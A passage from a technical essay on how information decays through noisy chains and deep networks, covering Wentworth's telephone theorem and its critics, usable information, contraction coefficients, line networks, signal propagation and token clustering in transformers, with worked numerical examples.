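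A lossy network is of interest only if it resembles the networks people use. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using eight random starting points for each noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average number of validation errors |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Small amounts of noise barely changed performance, and the noisy networks learned representations similar to those of the noiseless network. But the amount of information depends on a noise level that the researcher chooses. Halving the noise makes finer differences detectable, and as the noise goes to zero the information returns to its trivial value. For a language model trained without internal noise, there is no correct level to choose.

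The number of samples needed to measure information accurately can also grow exponentially with the width of the layer. For one small network, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples for a theoretical guarantee that the error was within about 10% of the plotted range. They used 4 million after checking that more didn't change the result. A transformer's residual stream has thousands of dimensions at each position, so it could require far more samples.

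Rounding seems less arbitrary, because computers do round. von Strauss ran several models on up to 100,000 prompts and rounded the stored last-position vectors. With 8 bits per number, no two prompts ended up with the same vector. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. He also derived a condition that guarantees no such collisions. If the rounding step is δ, each number moves by at most δ/2, so a vector of d numbers moves by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors can round to the same vector only if they were within √d · δ of each other. For this model √d = √4,096 = 64, so there are no collisions if the step is less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors.

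Even 4-bit rounding may lose little information. Suppose the 1,713 pairs had no prompts in common and came from 100,000 equally likely prompts at one layer. The prompts carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Rounding leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for 3,426 of them and none for the rest, so the average loss is 3,426/100,000 ≈ 0.034 bits.

In this experiment, the model passed the original activations to the next layer, and only the researcher's copy was rounded. Such rounded copies need not form a Markov chain. For example, suppose a neuron takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with equal probability, and the next layer multiplies them by ten. Rounded to whole numbers, the neuron's values are all 0 and carry no information, but the next layer's values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and carry 2 bits. The measured information rises because the next layer received the unrounded values. *The Information Bottleneck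 Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) draws the same distinction between noise in the network itself and the binning in earlier studies, which was only part of the measurement. The telephone theorem applies only if each layer receives the noisy or rounded message and nothing else.

### Usable information

Adding noise doesn't account for how the network encodes its information. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection with their example of the one-way permutation. When people claim that different systems learn the same abstractions, they mean that one could translate between the systems fairly easily, and mutual information doesn't measure that. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed, and that he had mainly worked on encoding over the previous month.

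Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that does depend on encoding. Choose a class V of permitted decoders, such as linear probes, which predict from a weighted sum of the activations. Each decoder f takes an observation x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y of the target. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best permitted decoder, and usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that loss:

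H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[X](Y) ]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible decoder, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only decoders that run in a reasonable time, I_V can be asymmetric. For example, if h is a one-way permutation, X has a great deal of usable information about h(X), because h is easy to compute, but h(X) has very little about X.

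Xu and colleagues emphasize that computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it makes the plans much easier to predict. A single network layer can also create usable information (worked). Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let the target Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pair (a, b) determines Y, so it has 1 bit of mutual information with Y. A linear probe that turns a weighted sum of a and b into a probability can do no better than always answering 50%, so the information usable by the probe is 0.

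If a layer adds the feature c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1, then a + b − 2c equals Y in all four cases, so a linear probe can predict Y with arbitrarily high confidence. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

This breaks the proof of the telephone theorem, which needs a quantity that never rises along the chain. If the next layer erases c, the one after recomputes it, and so on, the usable information alternates between 0 and 1 and never converges. The proof's link between lost information and a difference between posteriors also fails, because the best permitted decoder generally doesn't output the true posterior.

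A researcher could restore the inequality by letting the decoder at each layer run any of the network's later layers before applying the probe. Anything decodable after layer n + 1 would then also be decodable after layer n. But the measure would no longer reflect the computation those later layers do. In the example, the decoder at the first layer could compute c, so the usable information would be 1 bit from the start. Interpretability researchers usually want to know how much information a layer has made explicit, which can increase from one layer to the next.

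In current language models, the gap between total and usable information can be very large. In an experiment in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), a second network learned to reconstruct a text from a frozen model's last-position vector. For 512-token texts, it recovered 5.3% of the tokens from a Llama model with about a billion parameters and 5.6% from Qwen 3 0.6B. For 16-token texts, it recovered 35% and 36%. From a small transformer trained to predict the next token, it recovered 5.0% at 512 tokens, barely more than the 4.7% from an untrained one.

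A vector of limited width can hold more than this in decodable form. When the researchers trained a transformer of the same size specifically to reconstruct its input, it recovered 43% of the tokens in held-out texts. The low figures for ordinary language models therefore reflect both how those models encode earlier text and the limits of the decoder, which had roughly 24 hours on one H100 chip. If the map from prompts to vectors is injective, a vector still identifies a single prompt, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that computing that prompt efficiently is difficult.

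## Calculating how close a finite chain is to the limit

Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances, where a theorem about infinite distances may not be useful. Their example was a turning gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, because noise erases the information long before it gets that far.

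Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, found the same problem in Wentworth's later theorem about redundant information, which needs infinitely many variables. In one example he found, the mutual information in the infinite system is not the limit of the mutual information in larger and larger finite ones. He then asked what he could learn from the theorem about windows: "There are only finitely many windows!" Soares objected that the theorem works at infinity but fails in finite approximations. He did not object to physicists' equations that work in finite approximations but blow up at infinity.

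Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite approximations were clearly the right approach, and that he had left his proofs as sketches partly because he didn't yet know how best to handle the approximations. One of the reviewers replied that most of the work would be turning his ideas into non-trivial statements about finite systems.

A reader of the 2021 telephone post suggested that it might make more sense to ask how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, than whether it reaches infinity, because people keep losing detail as they walk away from a picture. This distance can be calculated if the noise in the chain is known.

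### A bound for any chain

In a chain of L steps from M₀ to M_L, the information about M₀ starts at the entropy H(M₀) and can't fall below zero, so the losses over all steps add up to at most H(M₀). The average loss per step is therefore at most H(M₀)/L, and at least one step loses no more than the average.

As in the proof of the telephone theorem, Pinsker's inequality turns this loss into a bound on the total variation (TV) between the posteriors before and after the step, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For at least one step n,

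E[ TV( P(M₀ | Mₙ), P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) ) ] ≤ √( H(M₀) / 2L )

with the entropy in nats. This holds for every Markov chain with finite H(M₀), at any length.

Suppose M₀ is one of ten equally likely classes and the network has 96 layers. The entropy is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, and the bound is √(2.303/192) = √0.0120 ≈ 0.11. So at some layer, the posterior over the ten classes differs from the next layer's by at most 11 percentage points on average. At least half of the layers lose no more than twice the average amount of information, so the bound for each of them is 0.155.

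Now let M₀ be a prompt with an entropy of 2,000 nats. The bound becomes √(2,000/192) ≈ 3.2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The network would need more than 1,000 layers for the bound to fall below 1, and about 83,000 to match the figure for the label. A prompt of only 170 tokens has this much entropy if the tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, although ordinary text has less per token.

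Even for the label, the bound is weaker than it looks. Two neighbouring layers can differ only slightly while both are far from the limit, because small changes add up over many layers. The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. In Wentworth's toaster example, the shells of air around the toaster can be arbitrarily thin. Thinner shells each lose less information, but the air between the toaster and the thermometer stays the same.

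A single noisy bit shows how far apart these two kinds of closeness can be (worked). Let each step flip a fair bit with probability δ. As with the increasingly careful messengers, each step multiplies the edge by 1 − 2δ. For δ = 0.01, the edge after 12 steps is 0.98¹² = 0.785. The message is right 89% of the time and carries 0.51 bits. After 96 steps the edge is 0.144, which leaves 0.015 bits. Other flip rates give very different results at the same depths:

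| Flip probability per step | Bits left after 12 steps | Bits left after 96 steps | Bits left in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |

The limit is the same in every row, so a researcher can't use it to work out which of these chains a network of 12 or 96 layers resembles.

### Contraction coefficients

To say how much can be left after a given number of steps, one needs a measure of how lossy each step is. The contraction coefficient η is the largest fraction of information that a noisy step can pass on. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, write it for a step from X to Y as

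η = sup I(U;Y) / I(U;X)

where the supremum runs over every variable U that affects Y only through X. For a bit that flips with probability δ, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)².

Coefficients multiply along a chain. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2014) points out that if every step has the same η, at most ηⁿ · H(M₀) is left after n steps. For δ = 0.01, η is 0.9604, so the bound is 0.62 bits after 12 steps and 0.021 after 96. The true values are 0.51 and 0.015. Unlike the telephone theorem, this finite-depth calculation bounds how much information reaches a particular layer.

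The coefficient is also closely related to deterministic constraints. When there are finitely many possible messages with a given distribution, we can draw a graph with a line from each message that can be sent to every message it might be received as. Polyanskiy and Wu cite a result by Ahlswede and Gács that the coefficient for that distribution is below 1 exactly when this graph is connected. If the graph has separate pieces, the sender and receiver always agree about which piece the message is in, which is a deterministic constraint. So if the noise and the distribution of messages stay the same from step to step, either some exact constraint exists or the information decays exponentially. This result adds a rate to Wentworth's slogan, "perfectly conserved or completely lost".

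The distribution matters because the players can choose what to send. Arrange the 26 letters in a circle, and suppose each player mishears a letter as the next one in the alphabet one time in ten. If everyone repeats what they hear, the letters drift around the circle and the information about the original letter decays to zero. If the players agree to use only A, C, E and so on, then anyone who hears A or B knows that the letter was A and can pass on A. They can now pass on any of 13 letters indefinitely without error, which is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, with the same noise. In a network, the trained weights decide how each layer encodes its message, so a researcher can't work out the constraints from the noise alone.

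Copies help in a similar way. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the coefficient for n parallel noisy bits approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. As a worked example, suppose a layer copies one bit onto eleven wires, noise flips each wire with probability 0.1, and the next layer takes a majority vote and copies the result onto eleven new ones. The vote is wrong only if at least six wires flip, which has probability 0.0003. After 96 layers, 0.82 bits remain, compared with less than 10⁻¹⁸ bits for a single wire with the same noise.

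### Chains of relays

Communication engineers study this situation as a line network, a row of relays joined by noisy links. *On Capacity of Line Networks* (Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti, 2007) analyzes lines where the source and destination can use codes of any complexity, but each relay must process the signal in blocks of a fixed length. Its main result is that, for an infinitely long line, the most information that can get through per use of the link is the rate of the best zero-error code of that length. A zero-error code uses only messages that the noise can never confuse with each other, like the thirteen alternate letters. According to *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), the capacity approaches this zero-error value exponentially fast as the line gets longer.

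This is close to an engineering version of the telephone theorem. Relays of limited complexity can carry information along an infinitely long chain only through distinctions that the noise never blurs.

But the result depends on holding the relays fixed while the line grows. *Scaling Laws for Line Networks* (Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti) recalls that if the relays may use blocks of any length, they can decode and re-encode reliably at every link, so a line of any length carries the full capacity of a single link. For the circle of letters, that capacity is log₂ 26 − 0.47 = 4.23 bits per letter, compared with 3.70 for the zero-error code.

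A surprisingly small increase in the relays' block length is enough to move from one regime to the other. The block length is the number of times a relay uses the link for each batch of symbols it handles together. *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives how the rate depends on the number of links, L, for links on which no zero-error code exists.

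| What the relays may use | How the best rate changes with L |
|---|---|
| A fixed block length | Falls exponentially |
| A fixed batch size, with a block length that grows like ln L | Falls like 1/ln L |
| Batch size, block length and memory that all grow like ln L | Can stay constant |

Yang and colleagues base their upper bounds on the chance that a whole block fails at once. As a worked example, suppose each link loses one packet in ten, and relays send N copies of every packet. A link loses the packet only if all N copies are lost, which has probability 0.1ᴺ. The packet's chance of getting through 96 links is 0.9⁹⁶ = 0.00004 with one copy, 0.99⁹⁶ = 0.38 with two, and 0.999⁹⁶ = 0.91 with three. For any fixed N, this chance still goes to zero as the number of links grows. But N only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of links to prevent this. The natural logarithm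 of 96 is only 4.6, and a transformer's residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position. If a network does have noise between its layers, it has ample room to protect some of its contents through all of them, and the infinite limit at fixed width would wrongly predict that those contents vanish.

### Relays for continuous signals

Activations are numbers rather than letters, so a better model of a noisy network has links that add Gaussian noise. In this model, each link adds noise of variance 1 to every coordinate, and the relays keep the signal's mean square at or below E per coordinate. Without a limit, the relays could amplify the signal until the noise was negligible.

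If each relay only rescales what it receives, each link multiplies the squared correlation between the two ends of the line by E/(1 + E). In a worked example with a single Gaussian number and E = 100, the signal is typically ten times the size of the noise, and 3.33 bits get through one link. After 12 links the squared correlation is (100/101)¹² = 0.887 and the information is 1.58 bits. After 96 links the information is 0.35 bits.

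Relays that can apply nonlinear functions preserve far more information over long chains. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that, under an average limit on the signal and with the best possible relays, the information left after n links falls at the rate (log log n)/(log n). This expression is about 0.33 for 96 links and 0.12 for a trillion. The result includes an unspecified constant factor, so it gives the shape of the decline but not the number of bits left in a 96-layer network.

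The scheme that achieves this rate discards almost all the information about the source's number at the start. The source sends a strong pulse if its number exceeds a high threshold, and zero otherwise. Each relay sends a fresh pulse if it received more than half a pulse, and a fresh zero otherwise. Pulses are rare, so the average power stays within the limit even though each pulse is strong enough to stand out from the noise. The relays pass on only whether the number exceeded the threshold, which is much closer to an abstraction than a faded copy of the number would be. But the length of the line must be known in advance to design the scheme, because longer lines need stronger and rarer pulses.

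If the limit applies to every signal rather than to the average, the decline is exponential again. This case seems closer to a transformer, because layer normalization gives each layer's input vectors a roughly fixed length. But the bound is useless for a wide network. Polyanskiy and Wu calculate that each link passes on at most a fraction 1 − 2Q(√(dE)) of the information, where d is the number of coordinates and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, and each one receives noise of typical size 1. Then E = 1 and √(dE) = 64, so the minimum loss that the bound guarantees at each layer is less than 10⁻⁸⁹⁰ of the information.

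That number is tiny because a layer could store one bit by pointing the entire vector in one of two opposite directions, and noise of this size would almost never turn one into the other. If a layer instead stores the bit as +1 or −1 in a single coordinate and the next layer reads the sign, the same noise flips it about 16% of the time, and less than 0.0001 bits are left after 12 such layers. The contraction coefficient describes the best-protected information, so it can be nearly 1 in a network that quickly loses most of what it computes.

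### Copies on a tree

Wentworth uses a piece of string to illustrate how information can outlast imperfect copying. Someone cuts two new strings to match its length, but each has an independent error of standard deviation σ, so neither matches exactly. They throw the original away and do the same with each of the two copies, then with each of the four, and so on.

The best estimate of the original length is the average of the strings in the latest round. Round n adds an error to this average with variance σ²/2ⁿ, since it averages 2ⁿ independent errors. The total variance is therefore

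σ² · (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ² · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

After 12 rounds, when there are 4,096 strings, this chain has almost reached its limit. The standard deviation of the strings' average length around the original length is 0.9999σ, and in the limit it is σ (worked). If the original length came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10σ, the strings carry 3.3293 bits about it after 12 rounds and 3.3291 in the limit. The averages of rounds 11 and 12 typically differ by σ/64. If someone copies only one string each round, 1.61 bits remain after 12 rounds, 0.51 after 96 and none in the limit.

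However, the number of strings doubles every round, so 96 rounds would take about 8 × 10²⁸ strings, whereas a network has a fixed width. Suppose the copying stops branching at 4,096 strings and each string gets only one successor from then on. Every further round adds σ²/4,096 to the variance of the average. By round 96 the variance is 1.020σ² and 3.31 bits remain, almost as many as at round 12. But the variance now grows without bound, so no information remains in the limit. At the depth of a real network, the information left in the fixed-width chain is therefore very close to the limit for the chain that keeps doubling, and far from its own limit of zero.

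Wentworth suspected that constraints that hold only in the limit always involve an average like this one. The chain of increasingly careful messengers is a counterexample, because it carries a single bit and involves no averaging.

For strings, the information survives no matter how large σ is. If the tree carries a bit and each copy flips it with probability δ, there is a threshold. Polyanskiy and Wu credit its discovery to Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman. One half of it follows from a bound that Polyanskiy and Wu distil from earlier work by Evans and Schulman. Delete each copy in the tree independently with probability 1 − η, where η = (1 − 2δ)². The fraction of information that reaches the last generation is at most the probability that an unbroken path still leads there from the root. Each surviving copy has 2η surviving children on average, and if that number is 1 or less, the family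 dies out. The critical flip rate solves

2 · (1 − 2δ)² = 1, so δ = (1 − 1/√2)/2 ≈ 0.146

Below this rate some information gets through, and a count of ones and zeros in the last generation is enough to show it. Write b for 2(1 − 2δ)². The squared correlation between the count at depth n and the original bit is

bⁿ / (1 + (b + b² + … + bⁿ)/2)

If b is greater than 1, this tends to 2(b − 1)/b, which is positive, so the last generation always retains some information about the root.

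The threshold is hard to see at finite depth (worked). The number of bits of information a generation holds is at most the probability of an unbroken path and at least the squared correlation divided by 2 ln 2. With δ = 0.14, where some information survives in the limit, the generation at depth 12 holds between 0.13 and 0.29 bits. With δ = 0.15, where none survives, it holds between 0.09 and 0.20 bits. These ranges overlap, so the bounds at depth 12 don't show which tree eventually loses all the information.

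The threshold also depends on the type of noise. Polyanskiy and Wu found no threshold on trees with Gaussian links. Relays within an average power limit can keep a guess of the root's value better than chance at every depth, no matter how weak the signal is.

### How slowly a sampling model forgets its prompt

The text a language model writes forms a lossy chain once the prompt has dropped out of the context window. Let the message be the last K tokens, where K is the length of the window, and suppose the prompt fits in the window. After the model has written K tokens, the message contains information about the prompt only through the prompt's influence on the generated text.

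Comparing two copies of the model that start from different windows gives a bound on that influence. The overlap of two next-token distributions is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let α be the smallest overlap between any two windows. One can arrange the random draws so that the two copies generate the same next token with probability at least α, whatever they have generated so far. They therefore agree K times in a row with probability at least αᴷ. Both windows then contain the same text, so the difference between the starting windows no longer affects the next-token distributions.

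The total variation between the two copies' windows after K tokens is therefore at most 1 − αᴷ. Polyanskiy and Wu quote two facts that turn this into a statement about information. Dobrushin's formula says that the contraction coefficient for total variation is the largest distance between the outputs for any two inputs. The coefficient for information is never larger. So after m windows of text,

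I(prompt; current window) ≤ (1 − αᴷ)ᵐ · H(prompt)

An ordinary model gives every token a nonzero probability. If its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, never differ by more than R, then α is at least e⁻ᴿ. The right-hand side then goes to zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution eventually loses all information about its prompt, and no deterministic constraint survives.

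The bound can shrink very slowly. With R = 20 and a window of 1,000 tokens, αᴷ could be as small as e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶, and the bound would then take about 10⁸⁶⁸⁶ windows to fall by half. Even if any two windows gave distributions with a 99% overlap, which no useful model would, αᴷ would be about 0.00004, and the bound would take about 16,000 windows, or 16 million tokens, to fall by half.

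These are upper bounds on what the model retains, and an actual model may lose information much sooner. Suppose the only lasting trace of a prompt is whether it was in English or French, and the model switches language with probability one in a million per token (worked). The current language then behaves like the noisy bit above. It carries 0.92 bits about the prompt's language after 10,000 tokens and 0.013 bits after a million. Someone who studied a 10,000-token transcript would reasonably call the language a conserved quantity, but it isn't conserved in the infinite limit.

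Many programs sample from only part of the distribution. Some discard all but the most probable tokens, so two windows may have no next token in common, in which case α is zero and the bound never falls. If a program always picks the most probable token, each window fully determines the next. Because there are finitely many windows, the text must eventually enter a cycle, and two prompts that lead to different cycles stay distinguishable forever. Changing one sampling setting can therefore create an exact constraint in the limit where there was none, with little visible difference over the first few thousand tokens.

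### Looking for plateaus

Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain where I(M₀;Mₙ) hardly changes. They wanted to know whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether each level changes gradually into the next.

Suppose a message consists of a fine detail and a coarse fact, each a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each step flips the detail with probability 0.1 and the fact with probability 0.0001.

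| Steps | Bits about the detail | Bits about the fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.003 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| 96 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0 (to any reasonable precision) | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The total drops quickly to about 1 bit and stays close to it for dozens of steps, during which the message is effectively the coarse fact. This is a fair model of the gear. Information about both its speed and the jiggling of its atoms would be lost in the infinite limit, but at intermediate distances only the jiggling has become irrelevant, so the speed is a good summary.

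Plateaus appear only when there is a large gap between rates of loss. If a message had many bits with flip rates spread evenly between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale, the total information would decline smoothly, and no distance would stand out as the natural place to stop. Even a single bit fades slowly. With steady noise, it takes about 38 times as many steps to fall to 0.1 bits as to fall to 0.9. A chain of 96 layers is barely long enough to show one such decline, let alone several plateaus. Plateaus in a network would more plausibly come from particular layers that discard information abruptly.

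Wentworth also described to the reviewers a newer version of the theorem that needs no chain. The procedure starts with n variables and a target Y, and repeatedly removes the variable whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses can't add up to more than H(Y), so for any ε above H(Y)/n, at some point removing any one of the remaining variables must lose less than ε. The other remaining variables then still carry nearly all the information that the full remaining set has about Y. The hypothesis is that interesting abstractions are found at such points.

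For a ten-class label and 4,096 activations, the bound H(Y)/n is 2.303/4,096 = 0.0006 nats, but the remaining variables may still contain no information about Y. If one activation records the label and the others are unrelated to it, removing that activation first loses all the information about Y, and later removals lose none. The procedure then finds a flat plateau at zero, so a researcher has to check how much information remains on a plateau as well as how flat it is.

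Flatness can also mislead at the other extreme. If a noiseless network never merges two prompts, the information about the prompt stays constant from the first layer to the last, and the "abstraction" it preserves is the complete prompt.

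## Measuring how signals change with depth and repeated generation

In a noiseless network, the mutual information between the prompt and each layer's activations can stay constant with depth. Researchers who study depth usually plot quantities that can rise or fall even when the mutual information doesn't change. Some measure distinguishability, which is how far apart the activations for two inputs are. Others measure probe accuracy, which is how well a simple classifier can predict a label from a layer's activations.

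As a worked example, suppose a layer holds 1,000 numbers of typical size 1, and two equally likely inputs give vectors with a correlation of 0.999999. Their squared distance is 1,000 × 2 × 0.000001 = 0.002, so they are about 0.045 apart, while each vector has a length of about 32. In exact arithmetic, the layer still carries the full bit about which input it received, and a linear probe with large enough weights can read that bit without error. But if noise of typical size 0.1 is added to every number, even the best observer picks the right input only 59% of the time, and the layer carries about 0.035 bits. A correlation near 1 therefore means that a little noise can destroy most of the information, even though the layer may still carry all of it when there is no noise.

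### Random networks

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated what happens to two inputs in a fully connected network before any training. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width, and the biases have variance σ_b². In a very wide network, the weighted sums that the units receive are then close to Gaussian. Their variance soon settles at a constant q*, and after that only the correlation c between the two inputs' sums still changes:

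c(l + 1) = ( σ_w² · E[ φ(u₁) φ(u₂) ] + σ_b² ) / q*

Here φ is the activation function, and u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation c(l).

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. The slope of the recursion at that point, χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(u)²], determines whether other pairs of inputs converge to it. If χ is below 1, the network is ordered and every pair moves towards a correlation of 1. If χ is above 1, the network is chaotic and every pair moves towards a lower correlation c*, including pairs that started out almost identical. A photograph of a cat and a slightly brighter copy then end up as far apart as the cat and a truck. This makes similar inputs easier to distinguish, but a probe that has to treat them alike will fail.

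Close to either limit, each layer multiplies the remaining gap by a roughly constant factor, so the gap shrinks like e^(−l/ξ), where l is the layer number and ξ is the depth scale. In the ordered phase, ξ equals −1/ln χ, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99. It becomes infinite at χ = 1, the boundary called the edge of chaos.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, though they didn't know why the factor was 6. At that depth the gap has shrunk by a factor of about e⁶ ≈ 400, so a network can come quite close to its limit and still learn. Gradient descent can't train much deeper networks, which come even closer. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, removes the edge of chaos because two copies of the same input lose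 different units. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

Few current networks have this plain design. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) showed that the correlation in these networks usually approaches its limit as a power of the depth, far more slowly than in plain networks.

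The reason is easiest to see when each layer adds tanh(Wx + b) to the stream x. After many layers the numbers in the stream are large, so most tanh outputs are close to +1 or −1, and each layer adds about 1 to the stream's mean square. By layer l the mean square is about l, so the next layer supplies only about 1/l of the total. If the streams for two inputs have a small correlation c, the outputs that the next layer adds have a correlation of (2/π) · arcsin c ≈ 0.637c. Each layer therefore mixes in a small share of less correlated material:

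c(l + 1) ≈ c(l) · (1 − 0.363/l)

The product of these factors shrinks like l^(−0.363). The table compares this with exponential decay, assuming each rule holds from the first layer (worked).

| Network | Gap left after 12 layers | Gap left after 96 layers | Layers until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, χ = 0.9 | 28% | 0.004% | 44 |
| Plain, χ = 0.99 | 89% | 38% | 458 |
| Residual, tanh | 41% | 19% | about 320,000 |

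A residual network of this kind is far from its limit at any depth used in practice. With ReLU units the gap shrinks faster, like 1/l², but still more slowly than any exponential.

The theory leaves out normalization and convolution, and in simulations without them the numbers in a ReLU network overflowed after about 100 layers. When Yang and Schoenholz trained residual networks on MNIST, the correlation, which measures closeness to the limit, didn't predict test accuracy. The growth of the gradients predicted accuracy for tanh networks, and the distance between two inputs' activations predicted it for ReLU networks.

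Later theory covers transformers, where attention can also make the tokens of a single prompt more similar. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyzes rank collapse, the extreme case in which every token ends up with the same vector. Sufficiently strong residual connections prevent it, and models that start out collapsed fail to train. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) found that the earlier theory also applies to gradients. Gradients grow as a power of the depth in transformers that normalize before each layer, and much faster when a tanh-like function replaces the normalization.

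*Transforming Rank* (2026) measures effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. In random ReLU networks with a residual stream and normalization, effective rank fell to a few percent of the width by layer 128, at every width from 128 to 1,024. By then, a component common to all inputs made up nearly all of the signal. On this measure, a random network of realistic depth does resemble its collapsed limit, but the analysis covers only networks at initialization.

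### Idealized transformers

Mathematicians can prove more about attention when they remove nearly everything else. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) treats each token as a point xᵢ on a sphere and depth as continuous time t. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with most weight on those already close to it:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ( Σⱼ e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) )

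Pᵢ removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere, and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. For a wide range of settings, the tokens provably merge into a single cluster as t goes to infinity, but the rate of convergence can be as small as e^(−β).

Two tokens are enough to show the effect of β (worked). If the angle between them is θ, the equation becomes

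dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ)))

If they start at a right angle and β = 1, they are within one degree of each other by t ≈ 5. With β = 9, they are still about 88.5 degrees apart at t = 96 and do not merge until t ≈ 470. If one unit of time stands for one layer, a 96-layer network with β = 9 would show almost no sign of the merger that the theorem guarantees.

With more tokens, small groups form early and then stay apart for a long time. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) simulates 200 tokens, each attending only to itself and earlier tokens, as in a language model. The tokens formed seven clusters by t = 150, and these had barely moved by t = 500, although a theorem in the paper guarantees that they eventually merge. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) studies these long-lived intermediate states, called metastable. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering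 in mean-field transformer models* (2024) argues that they probably matter for how well transformers work, and that results about infinite depth fail to describe them.

At any finite time, someone who knew the exact positions could run the equation backwards and recover where every token started, so the final merger loses no information in the telephone theorem's sense. For an observer with limited precision, though, the seven clusters could be a useful summary. If noise hid everything except which cluster each token had joined, the assignments would carry at most 200 × log₂ 7 ≈ 561 bits, and they would keep almost all of their information until the clusters began to merge. This is the kind of plateau that Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed looking for, and it occurs long before the limit.

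A trained transformer differs greatly from this model because its weights vary from layer to layer and feedforward networks act between the attention steps. The 2023 paper cautions that its single-cluster results hold for particular weight matrices and possibly over very long times, and it describes the long metastable phase as more consistent with trained models.

Since then, several researchers have made the model more realistic. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews how common normalization schemes change the speed of clustering and describes an abrupt change in behaviour for long contexts. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) shows how attention that changes over time can trap tokens in intermediate positions. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) defends using the same weights in every layer as an approximation to trained deep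 transformers, though it analyses only the forward pass, not training.

The most relevant extension is *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), which adds noise and trainable feedforward layers. Attention still pulls the tokens together at first, but training the feedforward layers allows the tokens to leave the clustered state. If real transformers behave similarly, the limit of attention alone poorly predicts the behavior of their last layers.

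### Trained models

In most of the language models that researchers have tested, the best general-purpose summaries come from layers before the last ones. We would expect them to come from the last layers if later layers acted like later players in a game of telephone, removing more and more irrelevant detail.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took a vector for each text from every layer of a model and used it for 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and reranking texts. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers trained to predict the next token; Mamba, which predicts the next token without attention; and BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

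By the data processing inequality, layers can't add information about the text, so the improvement up to the middle layers must come from making existing information more usable or gathering it into the vector that represents the text. The later decline may only mean that the information becomes harder to extract as the layers specialize in predicting the next token, not that it is lost.

Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the token vectors within a prompt spread out. They form the matrix of dot products between these vectors, divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. In a worked example, four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other score 2 bits. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.99, the four vectors are still distinct, but the largest share is 0.9925, the other three are 0.0025 each, and the score drops to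 0.08 bits.

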